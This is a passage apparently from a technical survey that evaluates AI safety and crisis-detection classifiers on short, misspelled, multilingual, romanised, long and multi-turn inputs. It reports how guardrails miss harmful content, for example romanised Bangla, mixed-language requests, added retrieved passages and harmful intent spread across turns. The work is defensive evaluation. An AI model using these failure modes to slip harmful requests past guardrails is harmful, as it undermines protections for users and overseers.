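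All 21 examples containing the phrase came from HateCheck, and 17 of them (81%) were hateful. That is hardly more than in the rest of the test suite. About 69% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, so 21 picked at random would include 14 or 15 hateful ones on average, and 17 would not be unusual. The phrase caused a problem because it appeared nowhere else in the training data, so the classifier had no ordinary uses of it to learn from. The other four examples, including a warning that threats against immigrants lead to jail, were harmless because of the words around the phrase, but a two-word message has no such words.

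Markov and colleagues looked for more phrases like this with their token-removal test, which takes out the least important tokens one at a time while the score stays at 0.8 or above. Suppose a crisis classifier gives 0.96 to this message:

"long day, my train was late again and i want to die"

After removing nine words, the tester might be left with "want to die" and a score of 0.88, and removing any of those three words might lower the score below 0.8. The classifier would then be relying on the right words. If the remaining words were "train late again", it would have learned to treat complaints about trains as a sign of crisis.

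In OpenAI's training data, about 97% of what survived the removals was unsafe language, judging by other companies' classifiers and lists of keywords. Staff read the other 3% themselves and found three kinds of fault:

- Meaningless symbols had survived, most often the full stop, which was adding to the score. Both of the wrongly flagged phrases end in one.
- Some texts had hardly shrunk at all. The classifier had probably memorised them whole, since it needed nearly every word to recognise them.
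- Typos and disguised words had left fragments that meant nothing by themselves.

Staff labelled these remaining messages by hand and added them to the training data. In effect, this gave the classifier correctly labelled examples of very short messages, chosen because it was getting them wrong.

The method takes a lot of computation. A simple version that tries every possible removal at each step needs up to about 16,000 classifier scores for a text of 180 tokens, so it suits an occasional check of the training data. It also works only on text that the classifier already flags, so it can't be used to find out why the classifier missed something. The figure of 97% may be too high, because the word "kill" passes a keyword check whether or not the sentence around it was a threat.

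### Short messages that depend on what came before

A classifier that reads only the latest message will misjudge some short replies, however good its training data is, because their meaning depends on the previous message. A user who types "yeah kind of" could be answering "Are you thinking about suicide?" or a question about whether they enjoyed a film. In moderation, "write it anyway" is harmless after a chatbot warns that a poem will be long, but not after it declines to write a threat. The classifier has to give both uses of a reply the same score, so it will get one of them wrong.

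Moving the threshold doesn't help, because identical messages get the same score. If one "yeah kind of" in 500 confirms suicidal thoughts, the service can either flag all 500 and raise 499 false alarms, or flag none and miss the one real case.

Shukla and colleagues tested whether AutoMod takes account of surrounding messages. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent on their own, and the same 35 when they were mixed with 100 harmless ones. This is consistent with a filter that scores each message separately, but the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones, so they shouldn't have changed any verdict even if AutoMod did consider context.

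In the World of Tanks messages that Pulipaka used as training data, 40.2% were exact duplicates, and 13.4% had the same text as another message but a different label. This suggests how often the text alone might not be enough to determine the label. Some labels may differ because the messages meant different things in different games. Others are probably labelling mistakes, and the data doesn't separate the two.

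HateCheck's cases are self-contained, as most templates are, so they don't test whether a classifier can use context. A developer can test this with pairs of cases that repeat the same message but change the one before it, so that the correct label changes too. A classifier that can't use context will give both cases the same label and get exactly half of them right.

Neither Pulipaka nor Markov and colleagues report error rates by message length, though a classifier can fail on short messages and still have a good overall score. Suppose a tenth of crisis messages have three words or fewer, and a classifier catches 30% of those and 86% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is about 80%, even though it misses 70% of the very short messages.

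### Correcting misspellings or adding them to the training data

A spell checker could repair messages before they reach the classifier. Ye and colleagues tried four on NoisyHate, and the best restored 75.5% of the altered words. For words with letters missing, the kind most like an ordinary typo, the four restored between 48% and 75%. A spell checker might also introduce errors, such as changing "unalive", a slang term for suicide, to "alive".

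Spelling augmentation adds misspelled copies of the training examples to the training data. In 2022 Markov and colleagues were still planning to do this, although some of their training text came from users and already contained misspellings. The PL-Guard, AutoMod and MulTypo studies tested finished models and did not try augmentation as a remedy.

Adding errors to training messages should help most when the errors resemble the ones users make and are equally common in crisis and harmless examples. HateCheck doesn't meet the second condition because all its deliberate misspellings are in hateful cases. That is probably why the BERT model that Luz de Araujo and Roth trained on HateCheck associated spaced-out letters with hate. The added errors also must not make a message's label wrong. For example, a script that deletes letters can turn "i cant cope" into "i can cope" while leaving it labeled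 as a crisis message.

Augmenting template sentences with misspellings adds many sentences but little variety. A HateCheck case averages about 48 characters, so deleting one character at a time gives up to 48 misspelled copies. Fifty templates with 3,600 filled-in sentences of that length would grow to more than 170,000 sentences, all built on the same fifty patterns. The classifier might learn that "tonihgt" means "tonight", but it would not learn what "kms" means, or what "yeah kind of" means after a question about suicide, because neither is a misspelling of anything in the templates.

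## Tests in other languages and in mixed languages

A classifier trained on English templates is unprepared for other languages in four ways, which have different remedies. The examples in the table are invented.

| Case | Example | What the training data lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A language absent from training | "ich kann nicht mehr" (German for "I can't go on") | Any labelled German |
| Translated training text | The same message, after the developer has put the English templates through translation software | German phrases that no English speaker thought of |
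| Two languages in one message | "no puedo más, work is too much" | Sentences where the decisive words are in one language and the rest in another |
| A familiar language in an unfamiliar script or dialect | "ami ar parchi na" (Bangla for "I can't take any more", in Latin letters) | Bangla in any script but its own |

### How English labels can work in German

Cross-lingual transfer means training a classifier on labels in one language and using it in another. It depends on the underlying pretrained model. A multilingual model learns from text in dozens of languages, with one vocabulary of tokens and one set of weights for all of them. Words for the same thing tend to appear in similar contexts across languages, and names, numbers and borrowed words give the languages some shared tokens. The model therefore often has similar internal states for a sentence and its translation. A classifier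 trained on English labels learns which internal states to flag, so it also flags a German sentence with similar states.

Suppose a linear probe gives an English message the score *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the average internal state and *b* a constant. Write the state for the German version as *x* + *s* + *e*, where *s* is a shift common to all German text and *e* is whatever differs in this one message. The German score is then

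(*w* · *x* + *b*) + *w* · *s* + *w* · *e*

The term *w* · *s* shifts every German score by the same amount. If the shift is 1.5, a harmless message that would score −1 in English (a probability of 27%) scores 0.5 in German (62%), and a threshold of 50% flags it by mistake. The messages keep their order, so a separate threshold for German corrects the shift completely. The term *w* · *e* can change the order, which no threshold can correct. It is likely to be large for idioms and slurs, which often have no close English counterpart, and for languages that are rare in the pretraining text. A tokeniser tends to split words in those languages into short fragments, and the model has few examples from which to learn what the fragments mean together.

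Tests on Polish by Krasnodębska and colleagues show that a classifier's performance in a language depends heavily on pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, which is multilingual, on Polish examples only, and its macro F1 on an English test set still rose from .789 to .836. HerBERT, which was pretrained in Polish, scored .828 on a Polish translation of that test set and .637 on the English original. *CREST* (2025) reports that its guardrail model beat competing models in French, Italian and Portuguese without any training data in those languages, although all three are common in pretraining text.

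OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier also relied heavily on transfer from English, since only about 5% of its training examples were in other languages. Nearly all the company's traffic was in English, and Markov and colleagues thought that supporting other languages properly would take more non-English data and perhaps a different tokeniser. Those remarks are four years old and shouldn't be used to judge OpenAI's later moderation models.

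### Multilingual HateCheck

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), the best-known test of transfer in moderation, is now mainly of historical interest. It extended HateCheck's functional tests to ten more languages. Native speakers with experience of hate-speech research adapted the English cases, replacing idioms and insults that would sound wrong in a literal translation. Grammar also complicated the templates. In German, "the immigrant" is "der Einwanderer" as a subject but "den Einwanderer" as an object, so one English slot becomes several German ones, for gender, number and case. A developer who only translates a template and its word list will produce some ungrammatical sentences.

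The team tested XLM-T, a multilingual model pretrained partly on tweets, after fine-tuning it on labelled tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Pandey and Mukherjee, 2023) later prompted GPT-3.5 to classify the same cases. The scores are F1, in percent.

| Language | XLM-T, hateful cases | XLM-T, harmless cases | XLM-T, macro F1 | GPT-3.5, macro F1 |
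|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian (in training) | 81.5 | 57.8 | 69.6 | 83.7 |
| Spanish (in training) | 79.9 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 84.2 |
| Portuguese (in training) | 83.5 | 53.4 | 68.5 | 87.1 |
| Mandarin | 81.8 | 61.1 | 71.5 | 82.7 |
| German | 82.6 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 83.6 |
| French | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.6 | 82.2 |
| Dutch | 80.1 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 85.1 |
| Polish | 76.1 | 56.4 | 66.2 | 81.5 |
| Arabic | 79.1 | 39.8 | 59.4 | 71.6 |
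| Hindi | 78.5 | 37.7 | 58.1 | 67.3 |

About 70% of the cases are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would score 82 on the hateful cases. Scores on those cases are therefore very little use, and the languages differ in their scores on the harmless cases.

Transfer worked surprisingly well for most languages without labelled training data. Dutch, French, German and Polish averaged 67.4 in macro F1, against 69.2 for the three training languages, and Mandarin, also without labels, scored highest of all. Arabic and Hindi did much worse with both models. The Hindi cases are written in Latin letters, which may partly explain the Hindi score.

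Some of XLM-T's errors in Hindi and Arabic seem to be a threshold problem. The model flagged too much in both languages, and in Hindi it correctly passed only 40.0% of positive statements about protected groups, compared with 81.4% in Italian. In Polish and Spanish it flagged too little. Röttger and colleagues concluded that a multilingual model may need very different calibration in each language. However, a new threshold would not fix everything. On harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, XLM-T's accuracy ranged from 10% to 44% across all languages, including those it was trained on.

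XLM-T often missed slurs even when it had been trained on data in the language being tested. It caught 43.3% of Spanish sentences containing a slur and 52.1% of Italian ones, probably because many of the slurs were rare or missing in its training tweets. It caught 76.9% in Arabic, but it flagged so much Arabic text that it would have caught many slurs without recognising them.

### Template scores and real tweets

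Templates produced 88.6% of the cases in Multilingual HateCheck, and the average case has 8.5 words. The suite tests whether a classifier can handle a language, but not whether it can handle the way people use that language. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on random samples of 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, all from one day in September 2022. Three people labeled each tweet. The classifiers averaged an AUPRC of 87.2% on the HateCheck suites and 9.4% on the tweets.

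The drop in AUPRC from 87.2% on the template cases to 9.4% on the tweets can't be put down to artificial wording alone. AUPRC, like precision, falls as hate becomes rarer, and hate made up about 70% of the template cases but 0.7% of the tweets. At those rates, a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would have a precision of 95% on the template cases and 5% on the tweets.

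The results for individual languages are more telling. These are the AUPRC scores, in percent, for Google's Perspective.

| Test data | Arabic | English | French | German | Portuguese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck suites | 89.6 | 95.1 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Random tweets | 10.2 | 10.1 | 37.7 | 18.8 | 14.5 | 34.1 |

English and Spanish scores differ by less than a point on the templates, but on real tweets the Spanish score is more than three times the English one. Differences in prevalence may explain part of this gap. Another cause is tweets that are offensive but not hateful, which made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. There were 2.5 of these offensive tweets for every hateful one in French and 19 in Portuguese. The HateCheck suites have roughly the same mix of cases in every language, so they can't show this effect.

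Tonneau and colleagues stress the gap between European languages, which averaged 23.1% with the best classifier for each, and Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, which averaged 9.3%. But English, which has by far the most training data, did no better than Arabic or Indonesian, so a shortage of labelled data can't be the only reason for low scores.

### Translated text and native text

Most multilingual guardrail data is translated from English. *SEA-Guard* (2026) argues that machine translation is poor for many Southeast Asian languages and that translated data often leaves out locally sensitive subjects. This is plausible, but the measured drop in performance from training on translated data varies a good deal.

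Krasnodębska and colleagues added machine-translated English data to their hand-labelled Polish training examples in two batches, first from WildGuard and then from PolyGuard. The table gives HerBERT's macro F1 on two tests.

| Training data | Test text written in Polish | Test text translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| Polish examples | .927 | .678 |
| Plus 8,029 translated examples | .931 | .785 |
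| Plus 135,497 more translated examples | .935 | .828 |

The translated examples raised the score on translated text by .150, but on text written in Polish by only .008. A developer with only the translated test would have greatly overestimated how much the examples help with text written in Polish. Part of the larger gain arose because the examples and the translated test both derive from WildGuard. The score on text written in Polish was already .927, which left little room to improve.

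Training on translations can still work well. No version of HerBERT was trained on translated text alone, but PolyGuard-Qwen, a much larger model trained mostly on translations, scored .924 on the text written in Polish, almost level with HerBERT's .927. Language models, not Polish users, wrote both the prompts and the answers in that Polish text.

The closest comparison for test data is *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models in seven Southeast Asian languages. One set of prompts was translated from English benchmarks by software and corrected by people. Native speakers wrote another set about local subjects, with an English version of each prompt. The average AUPRC was 5.7 points lower than in English on the translated prompts and 6.1 points lower on the native ones, which is practically the same drop. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores. The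 drop varied widely between models. On the native prompts, GPT-4o fell from 98.9 in English to 98.1, and Llama Guard 4 fell from 94.6 to 84.7.

Those native prompts are still simulated messages, because the writers were asked for a safe and an unsafe prompt on each subject. AUPRC also doesn't change when all of a language's scores shift by the same amount, but a service that keeps its English threshold could then miss many more messages.

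*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. It combines Bangla prompts from six sources. Most of the harmful prompts were translated or adapted from English, but one source drew on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. Six language models, asked to rate each prompt at one of four severity levels, were right for only 9.0% of the prompts from that source. This figure exaggerates the difficulty, because 88 of the source's 108 test prompts belong to the top level, which the models seldom chose for any prompt. The models' replies are a fairer measure, since the right response to both of the top two levels is to refuse. The models replied appropriately to 53.9% of the prompts from that source, compared with 68% to 83% for the other sources.

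A classifier can score equally well on two tests translated from English and still fail on expressions that English lacks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an F1 of 86.1 for its guardrail on both its own multilingual test and PolyGuard's, and presents the match as reassuring. Both tests consist of translated English, so neither would reveal this weakness. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided translation by having language models write prompts directly in 13 languages and regional varieties, based on local AI regulations. This covers local rules better, but the messages are still simulated, and people agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time.

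### Mixed languages and unfamiliar scripts

Kabir and colleagues' main experiment varies only how the prompts are written. They prepared three versions of each of 2,049 test prompts: one in Bangla script, one in Bangla with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu words, and one in Bangla written in Latin letters. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that each classifier passed as safe.

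| Classifier | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, prompted | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| Command A+, prompted | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 |

Writing messages in Latin letters roughly doubled the misses of the two best guardrails. Mixing languages did little harm on average, but five of the six language models missed a mixed-language request for help disposing of a corpse, which all six flagged when it was written in Bangla script.

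Some of the misses may reflect differences in policy. Nearly a quarter of the prompts labeled unsafe are insults or provocations with no request for dangerous help, which a guardrail might deliberately allow. That could partly explain why IndicGuard missed 30.3% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script, even though *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of .88 on its own test, close to its .89 in English. Policy differences can't explain the jump to 62.9%, because the prompts and labels are the same in every column.

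The mixed versions are also an easy test, because software swapped individual words without following the grammar that bilingual speakers use and left most of the Bangla words in place. Nobody checked the results by hand. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a set of functional tests for Hindi, found that all the models of its time did very poorly on its multilingual cases.

Kabir and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, MuRIL, on each version separately to see whether training in one script carries over to another. After training on Bangla script alone, its macro F1 was 87.2 on that script, 76.3 on mixed text and 39.4 on Latin letters. After training on Latin letters alone, it was 80.2 on Latin letters and 44.7 on Bangla script. MuRIL's pretraining had included the same text in both scripts, but this evidently wasn't enough for training in one script to carry over well to the other. When trained on all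 three versions, the model scored at least 84.4 on each.

This suggests respelling the training set in Latin letters as a precaution, which software can do easily without changing a word. Real users' spelling will be harder to match, since they don't all romanise a word in the same way. Multilingual HateCheck has similar results for other scripts. XLM-T detected 60.9% of hateful Arabic cases in Arabizi, the chat spelling that uses Latin letters and digits, and at least 83% of those with three other kinds of Arabic respelling.

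The fine-tuned MuRIL passed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any version, but templates may have made that result look better than it is. The sources contained few harmless prompts, so Kabir and colleagues took negative product reviews and inserted each into one of ten customer-support templates. The resulting prompts make up 576 of the 698 harmless test prompts, and the same ten templates appear in the training data. A classifier could learn to pass anything with a customer-support frame and flag nearly everything else. MuRIL classified all the templated complaints correctly, but it might flag other harmless prompts, such as a Bangla speaker's request for a recipe.

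A classifier that handles a language well in one country may also do badly on it when the speakers come from another. On English-language tweets from Nigeria, Tonneau and colleagues found an AUPRC of 8.6% for Perspective and 30.9% for the best open-source model for that country. Both models scored the same tweets, so differences in prevalence cannot explain the gap.

### Crisis language outside English

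*Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (2024) describes a developer who collects English words for death and suicide and has software translate them. The translated lists will contain each language's words for death but miss the most useful entries, idioms that never mention it. Examples are the Danish "put down the wooden clogs" and the Turkish "put up the horseshoes", which both mean "kick the bucket". These idioms refer to dying in general, but expressions of despair pose the same problem. The German "Ich kann nicht mehr" ("I can't go on") can express despair without any word for death or harm, and people also say it when they are too full for dessert. A translated template such as "I want to [ACTION] tonight" would not teach a classifier either meaning.

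Training on translated posts avoids some of this, because the originals are real. Zevallos and Schoene (2024), in *The First Multilingual Model For The Detection of Suicide Texts*, translated labelled Spanish tweets into English, German, Catalan, Portuguese and Italian, and their best model reached an F1 above 85%. For the other five languages, however, that score appears to measure how well the model recognises translated Spanish tweets, and a German speaker in crisis may not use the same phrases as those translations.

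Good results on a multilingual guardrail benchmark don't show that a classifier can detect users in crisis either. BanglaShield lists suicide among requests for high-risk help, and the example for the corresponding category in PL-Guard is encouraging suicide. Someone who types "ami ar parchi na" is not requesting such help or encouraging suicide.

Collecting real examples is slow because they are rare, and active learning that starts from English templates would mostly pick out messages that resemble translated English. Native speakers can write test cases much faster, and can include local idioms and their harmless uses. These tests can show that a classifier misses a known expression, but not how often people in crisis use it.

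## Tests with long messages and long conversations

Someone in crisis may say so in one sentence of a two-page message about other things. Someone else may never say so outright, and the danger becomes clear only when a reader combines several remarks from an evening of chat. A classifier that can find one alarming sentence will handle the long message, but it can miss the danger in the chat because no single sentence there is alarming.

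### How a probe combines its scores

An activation probe scores each token and then has to combine the scores into a single number, a step called pooling. Two invented texts can show how pooling methods differ. The first comes from someone in crisis and contains ten consecutive tokens that score +3 each. The second is harmless but includes a question about closing a frozen program, in which the word "kill" scores +5. Every other token in both texts scores −1, and the probe flags a text when the pooled score is above 0.

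| Pooling method | Crisis text, 1,000 tokens | Crisis text, 100,000 tokens | Harmless text, 1,000 tokens | Harmless text, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.96 | −1.00 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 0.42 | −0.98 | −0.69 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Moving average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rolling window of ten tokens | 3.0 | 3.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

As in the earlier dilution example, averaging over all the tokens makes the signal from the ten crisis tokens too weak to detect. Attention pooling, with relevance scores of 4 for the crisis tokens and 0 for the rest, flags the crisis text when the input is 1,000 tokens long but not when it is 100,000.

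The maximum avoids dilution, but one stray word makes the harmless text score higher than the crisis text. The moving average goes through the text in order and sets each new value halfway between the previous value and the current token's score. The probe uses the highest value the average reaches. "Kill" raises the average from −1 to 2, so the harmless text still gets flagged.

A rolling window averages the scores in every run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It classifies all four texts correctly, because "kill" shares its window with nine ordinary tokens while the crisis tokens fill a whole window. It can still miss a signal shorter than the window. If a two-token slang term were the only sign of crisis, the highest average would be (2 × 3 − 8 × 1) / 10 = −0.2, and the probe would not flag the message. Kramár and colleagues' version takes an attention-weighted average inside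 each window, which helps with very short signals but also gives stray words more influence.

### Probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues compared these methods on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks that security experts had selected and labelled, 1,206 short harmless prompts, and 41 harmful conversations. They counted anything under 10,000 tokens as short.

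The long test prompts were short requests padded with code from public repositories until each prompt nearly filled Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The test conversations were synthetic. The harmful ones began innocently and escalated to an explicitly malicious request, and the harmless ones followed a similar course without turning malicious. All figures in the table are percentages.

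| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 5.41 | 75.41 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 35.91 | 3.28 |
| Attention probe, with long training prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 29.34 | 4.92 |
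| MultiMax probe | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 | 30.50 | 3.28 |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 | 20.85 | 9.84 |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 13.51 | 19.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.37 | 55.41 | 0.2 | 27.41 | 14.75 |

The mean linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the probe would have caught two. The attention probe's miss rate rose from 9.98% to 87.88%. The short and long attacks came from different sets of requests, but that difference can't plausibly explain increases this large. Both probes raised very few false alarms on long harmless prompts, but only because they flagged almost nothing that long. A developer who tested long inputs only for false alarms would not have discovered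 that the probes missed most long attacks.

The probes that use a maximum have the opposite problem. MultiMax has several heads, each of which learns its own way of scoring tokens, and it adds up the highest score from each head. In a million tokens of harmless code, most heads will probably give at least one token an unusually high score, and these tokens needn't be related. If length raises each head's maximum by 0.3, the total rises by 3 with ten heads and by 6 with twenty. This may be why the version with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts, while one with fewer heads flagged 7.76%. Chance may also have played a part, since the results of some maximum-based probes varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting values.

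Ordinary tests on short prompts would not have revealed the 20-head probe's problem with long ones. The probe flagged only 1.12% of short harmless prompts, and Kramár and colleagues chose every threshold using only short prompts.

After training on data that included long prompts, the attention probe missed only 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts. But training cost 22 times as much, because the internal states for such long prompts don't all fit in the training chips' memory and the software had to keep moving them in and out. The rolling-window probe did almost as well without any long training prompts, so a developer who can't afford long-context training can get most of the benefit from better pooling.

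Neither remedy helped much with conversations. The attention probe with long-context training still missed 29.34% of the harmful ones, and the rolling-window probe missed 26.25%. The training data contained only 41 harmful conversations, so the probes had few examples from which to learn how a conversation escalates. The harmful conversations were also easier to detect than a veiled disclosure would be, because each eventually contained an explicit request.

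The moving-average probe missed only 5.41% of harmful conversations, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguishes the two. The other false-alarm rates for conversations are imprecise because only 61 of the 320 test conversations seem to have been harmless, so the gap between 3.28% and 8.20% is three conversations.

The miss rates also depend on how Kramár and colleagues weighted misses against false alarms. When they gave misses a fifth of the usual weight, the attention probe's miss rate on conversations rose from 35.91% to 59.85%. A crisis service that preferred false alarms to misses would move its threshold to reduce misses.

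Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted judge, avoided dilution and missed about as many long attacks as short ones. The cheaper Flash Lite missed 55.41% of the long attacks when given the same instructions and text. Evidently, giving a weaker model the whole text isn't enough to prevent dilution.

None of this shows that a probe would fail on a two-page message, which has about 1,000 words, or perhaps 1,300 tokens, and would count as short in this study. A 15-token sentence makes up about 1% of such a message, while a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. The study also concerned cyberattacks, and its training data was not templated. However, a probe trained on nine-word templates would encounter unfamiliar lengths in much shorter messages than one trained on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens.

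### How much of the text is harmful, and where

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested inputs closer in length to what people type. They joined sentences from tweets and Wikipedia comments into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked three small chat models (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) to identify the harmful sentences by number. They repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences. The models had no extra training for the task, so the results apply to prompted chat models and not to classifiers trained on templates.

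When Ghorbanpour and Fraser added harmless sentences without changing the number of harmful ones, both sensitivity and precision fell. Precision usually falls anyway when harmful sentences become rarer, so the fall in sensitivity is better evidence that the extra text made the harmful ones harder to find.

The position test used lists of 1,500 tokens in which a quarter of the text was harmful. The models generally found the largest number of harmful sentences when these were in the first third of the list and the smallest number when they were in the last third. Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two of the three datasets. If this pattern holds for crisis messages, a judge is most likely to miss a user who describes a bad week at length and mentions suicide in the last line.

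Harmful sentences were harder to detect when the wording was indirect, both one at a time and in long lists. Given one sentence at a time, Qwen 2.5 caught 88.5% of openly hateful sentences and 68.6% of those that only implied hate.

Llama 3 flagged 71% of the hate-speech dataset when given single sentences, although only 38% of the dataset was hateful. In long lists, it flagged close to the true share but often chose the wrong sentences. A developer who monitors only the number of flags could mistake this for an improvement.

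A service usually needs one verdict on a whole message, which is easier than listing every harmful sentence in it. A judge that finds each harmful sentence half the time will miss all of them in only about one in 1,000 messages that contain ten, but in half of the messages that contain just one. Even in the experiment's sparsest lists, 5% of the sentences were harmful, several times the share that a single sentence has in a two-page message. The sentences in the lists were also unrelated to each other, whereas the surrounding sentences in a real message might help a judge understand an ambiguous line or might make it seem harmless.

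### Harmless text that changes the verdict

Adding even a short text can change a verdict. Many chatbots look up relevant documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrail models on the same queries with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's open GPT-oss models with a moderation prompt. The passages didn't change what the user was asking for, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

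| Queries | Number | Verdicts that changed | Share of those changes that were new mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6,795 | 10.9% | 72% |
| Safe | 1,569 | About 14% | 33% |

Adding encyclopaedic text made both harmful and safe queries more likely to pass. The simplest explanation is that the text makes a prompt seem more innocent. This often corrected false alarms on safe queries, but She et al. took those queries from two benchmarks of innocent questions that sound dangerous, so there were many false alarms to correct. The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic. Llama Guard 4 did worst on harmful queries. Its verdict changed on 24% of them, and about 90% of those changes were from right to wrong, which raised its miss rate by about 19 percentage points.

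Most of the changes appeared with a single passage, and increasing the number to ten added few more. She and her colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. For two of the models, though, more of the changed verdicts were mistakes when there were more passages. Between one passage and ten, the share of mistakes rose from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4 and from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3.

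Telling the models to ignore the retrieved passages made three of the five more consistent, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining verdict changes were mistakes. Asking the larger GPT-oss model to reason for longer reduced the rate of changed verdicts on harmful queries by only about half a percentage point.

A user who surrounds a disclosure with details about work and the weather might get the same effect without intending to. The study does not test this, because its harmful queries came from benchmarks and its extra text came from an encyclopaedia. It does show that a classifier can classify a sentence correctly on its own but misclassify it when other text surrounds it, which a test made of isolated templates cannot reveal.

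### Six messages and four ways to score them

Better pooling cannot help when no part of the text is alarming. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this situation with three conditions. The conversation as a whole is harmful. Every turn *t*ᵢ, judged alone, has a score *g*(*t*ᵢ) below the threshold *τ* for single turns. And some score *G* that also uses the earlier turns reaches the threshold *θ* for conversations:

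max *g*(*t*ᵢ) < *τ*, but max *G*(*t*ᵢ given *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁) ≥ *θ*

Their examples are mostly of people extracting forbidden information in harmless-looking pieces, but the definition fits a gradual disclosure equally well.

Suppose a user sends a chatbot six messages in one evening. She asks how to cancel a gym membership, then for help with a note to go with the guitar she is giving her nephew, then for a pasta recipe. She mentions that she has hardly slept since March. She asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit of a tenant who "isn't around". Finally, she thanks the chatbot and says things will be quiet soon.

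Suppose 2% of users are in crisis, and a user in crisis is 1, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 5 times as likely as any other user to send these messages, respectively. If the messages are independent, a classifier that correctly used every message so far would give these probabilities of crisis after each one.

| What the classifier uses | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 2% | 6% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 9% |
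| Last three messages | 2% | 6% | 6% | 11% | 14% | 45% |
| Whole dialogue | 2% | 6% | 6% | 11% | 33% | 71% |
| Running score | 2% | 6% | 5% | 9% | 25% | 56% |

With a threshold of 50%, only the whole-dialogue and running-score methods flag her, both at the sixth message. The score for the latest message alone never exceeds 9%. Lowering the threshold to 9% would flag her, but it would also flag every user who sent the same last message for some other reason. By the end, the three-message window no longer includes the mention of the guitar, which a five-message window would have kept.

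The running score carries one number from message to message:

new score = 0.9 × old score + ln(*r*)

*r* is how many times as likely someone in crisis is to send the latest message as someone who isn't, and the odds of crisis are 2/98 times *e* raised to the score. The factor of 0.9 gives older evidence less weight, so that a worrying remark from last month doesn't count forever. It also reduces sensitivity somewhat, which is why this row ends at 56% instead of 71%.

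A running score takes little compute because the classifier processes each message once. A judge that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes a total of 5,050 messages over a 100-message conversation. The dilution already seen in long prompts may also affect this judge, so the 71% is what a perfect reader would conclude and may not hold for a real model.

A judge that has the whole dialogue can use one message to interpret another, which adding up separate scores cannot do. Suppose the user had written in her first message that she was leaving the gym because she was emigrating on Saturday. This would explain the guitar, the deposit and the quiet. Taken alone, though, the message is as likely to come from someone in crisis as from someone who is not, so *r* is still 1 and the running score still ends at 56%. The judge could connect the remarks and not flag her.

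The mental-health chatbot Ash has a limited memory of this kind. According to *Beyond Simulations*, once Ash's classifier confirms a suicide risk, the service monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. This memory starts only after a detection, so it cannot combine weak signs that appear before the detection.

### Benchmarks for conversations

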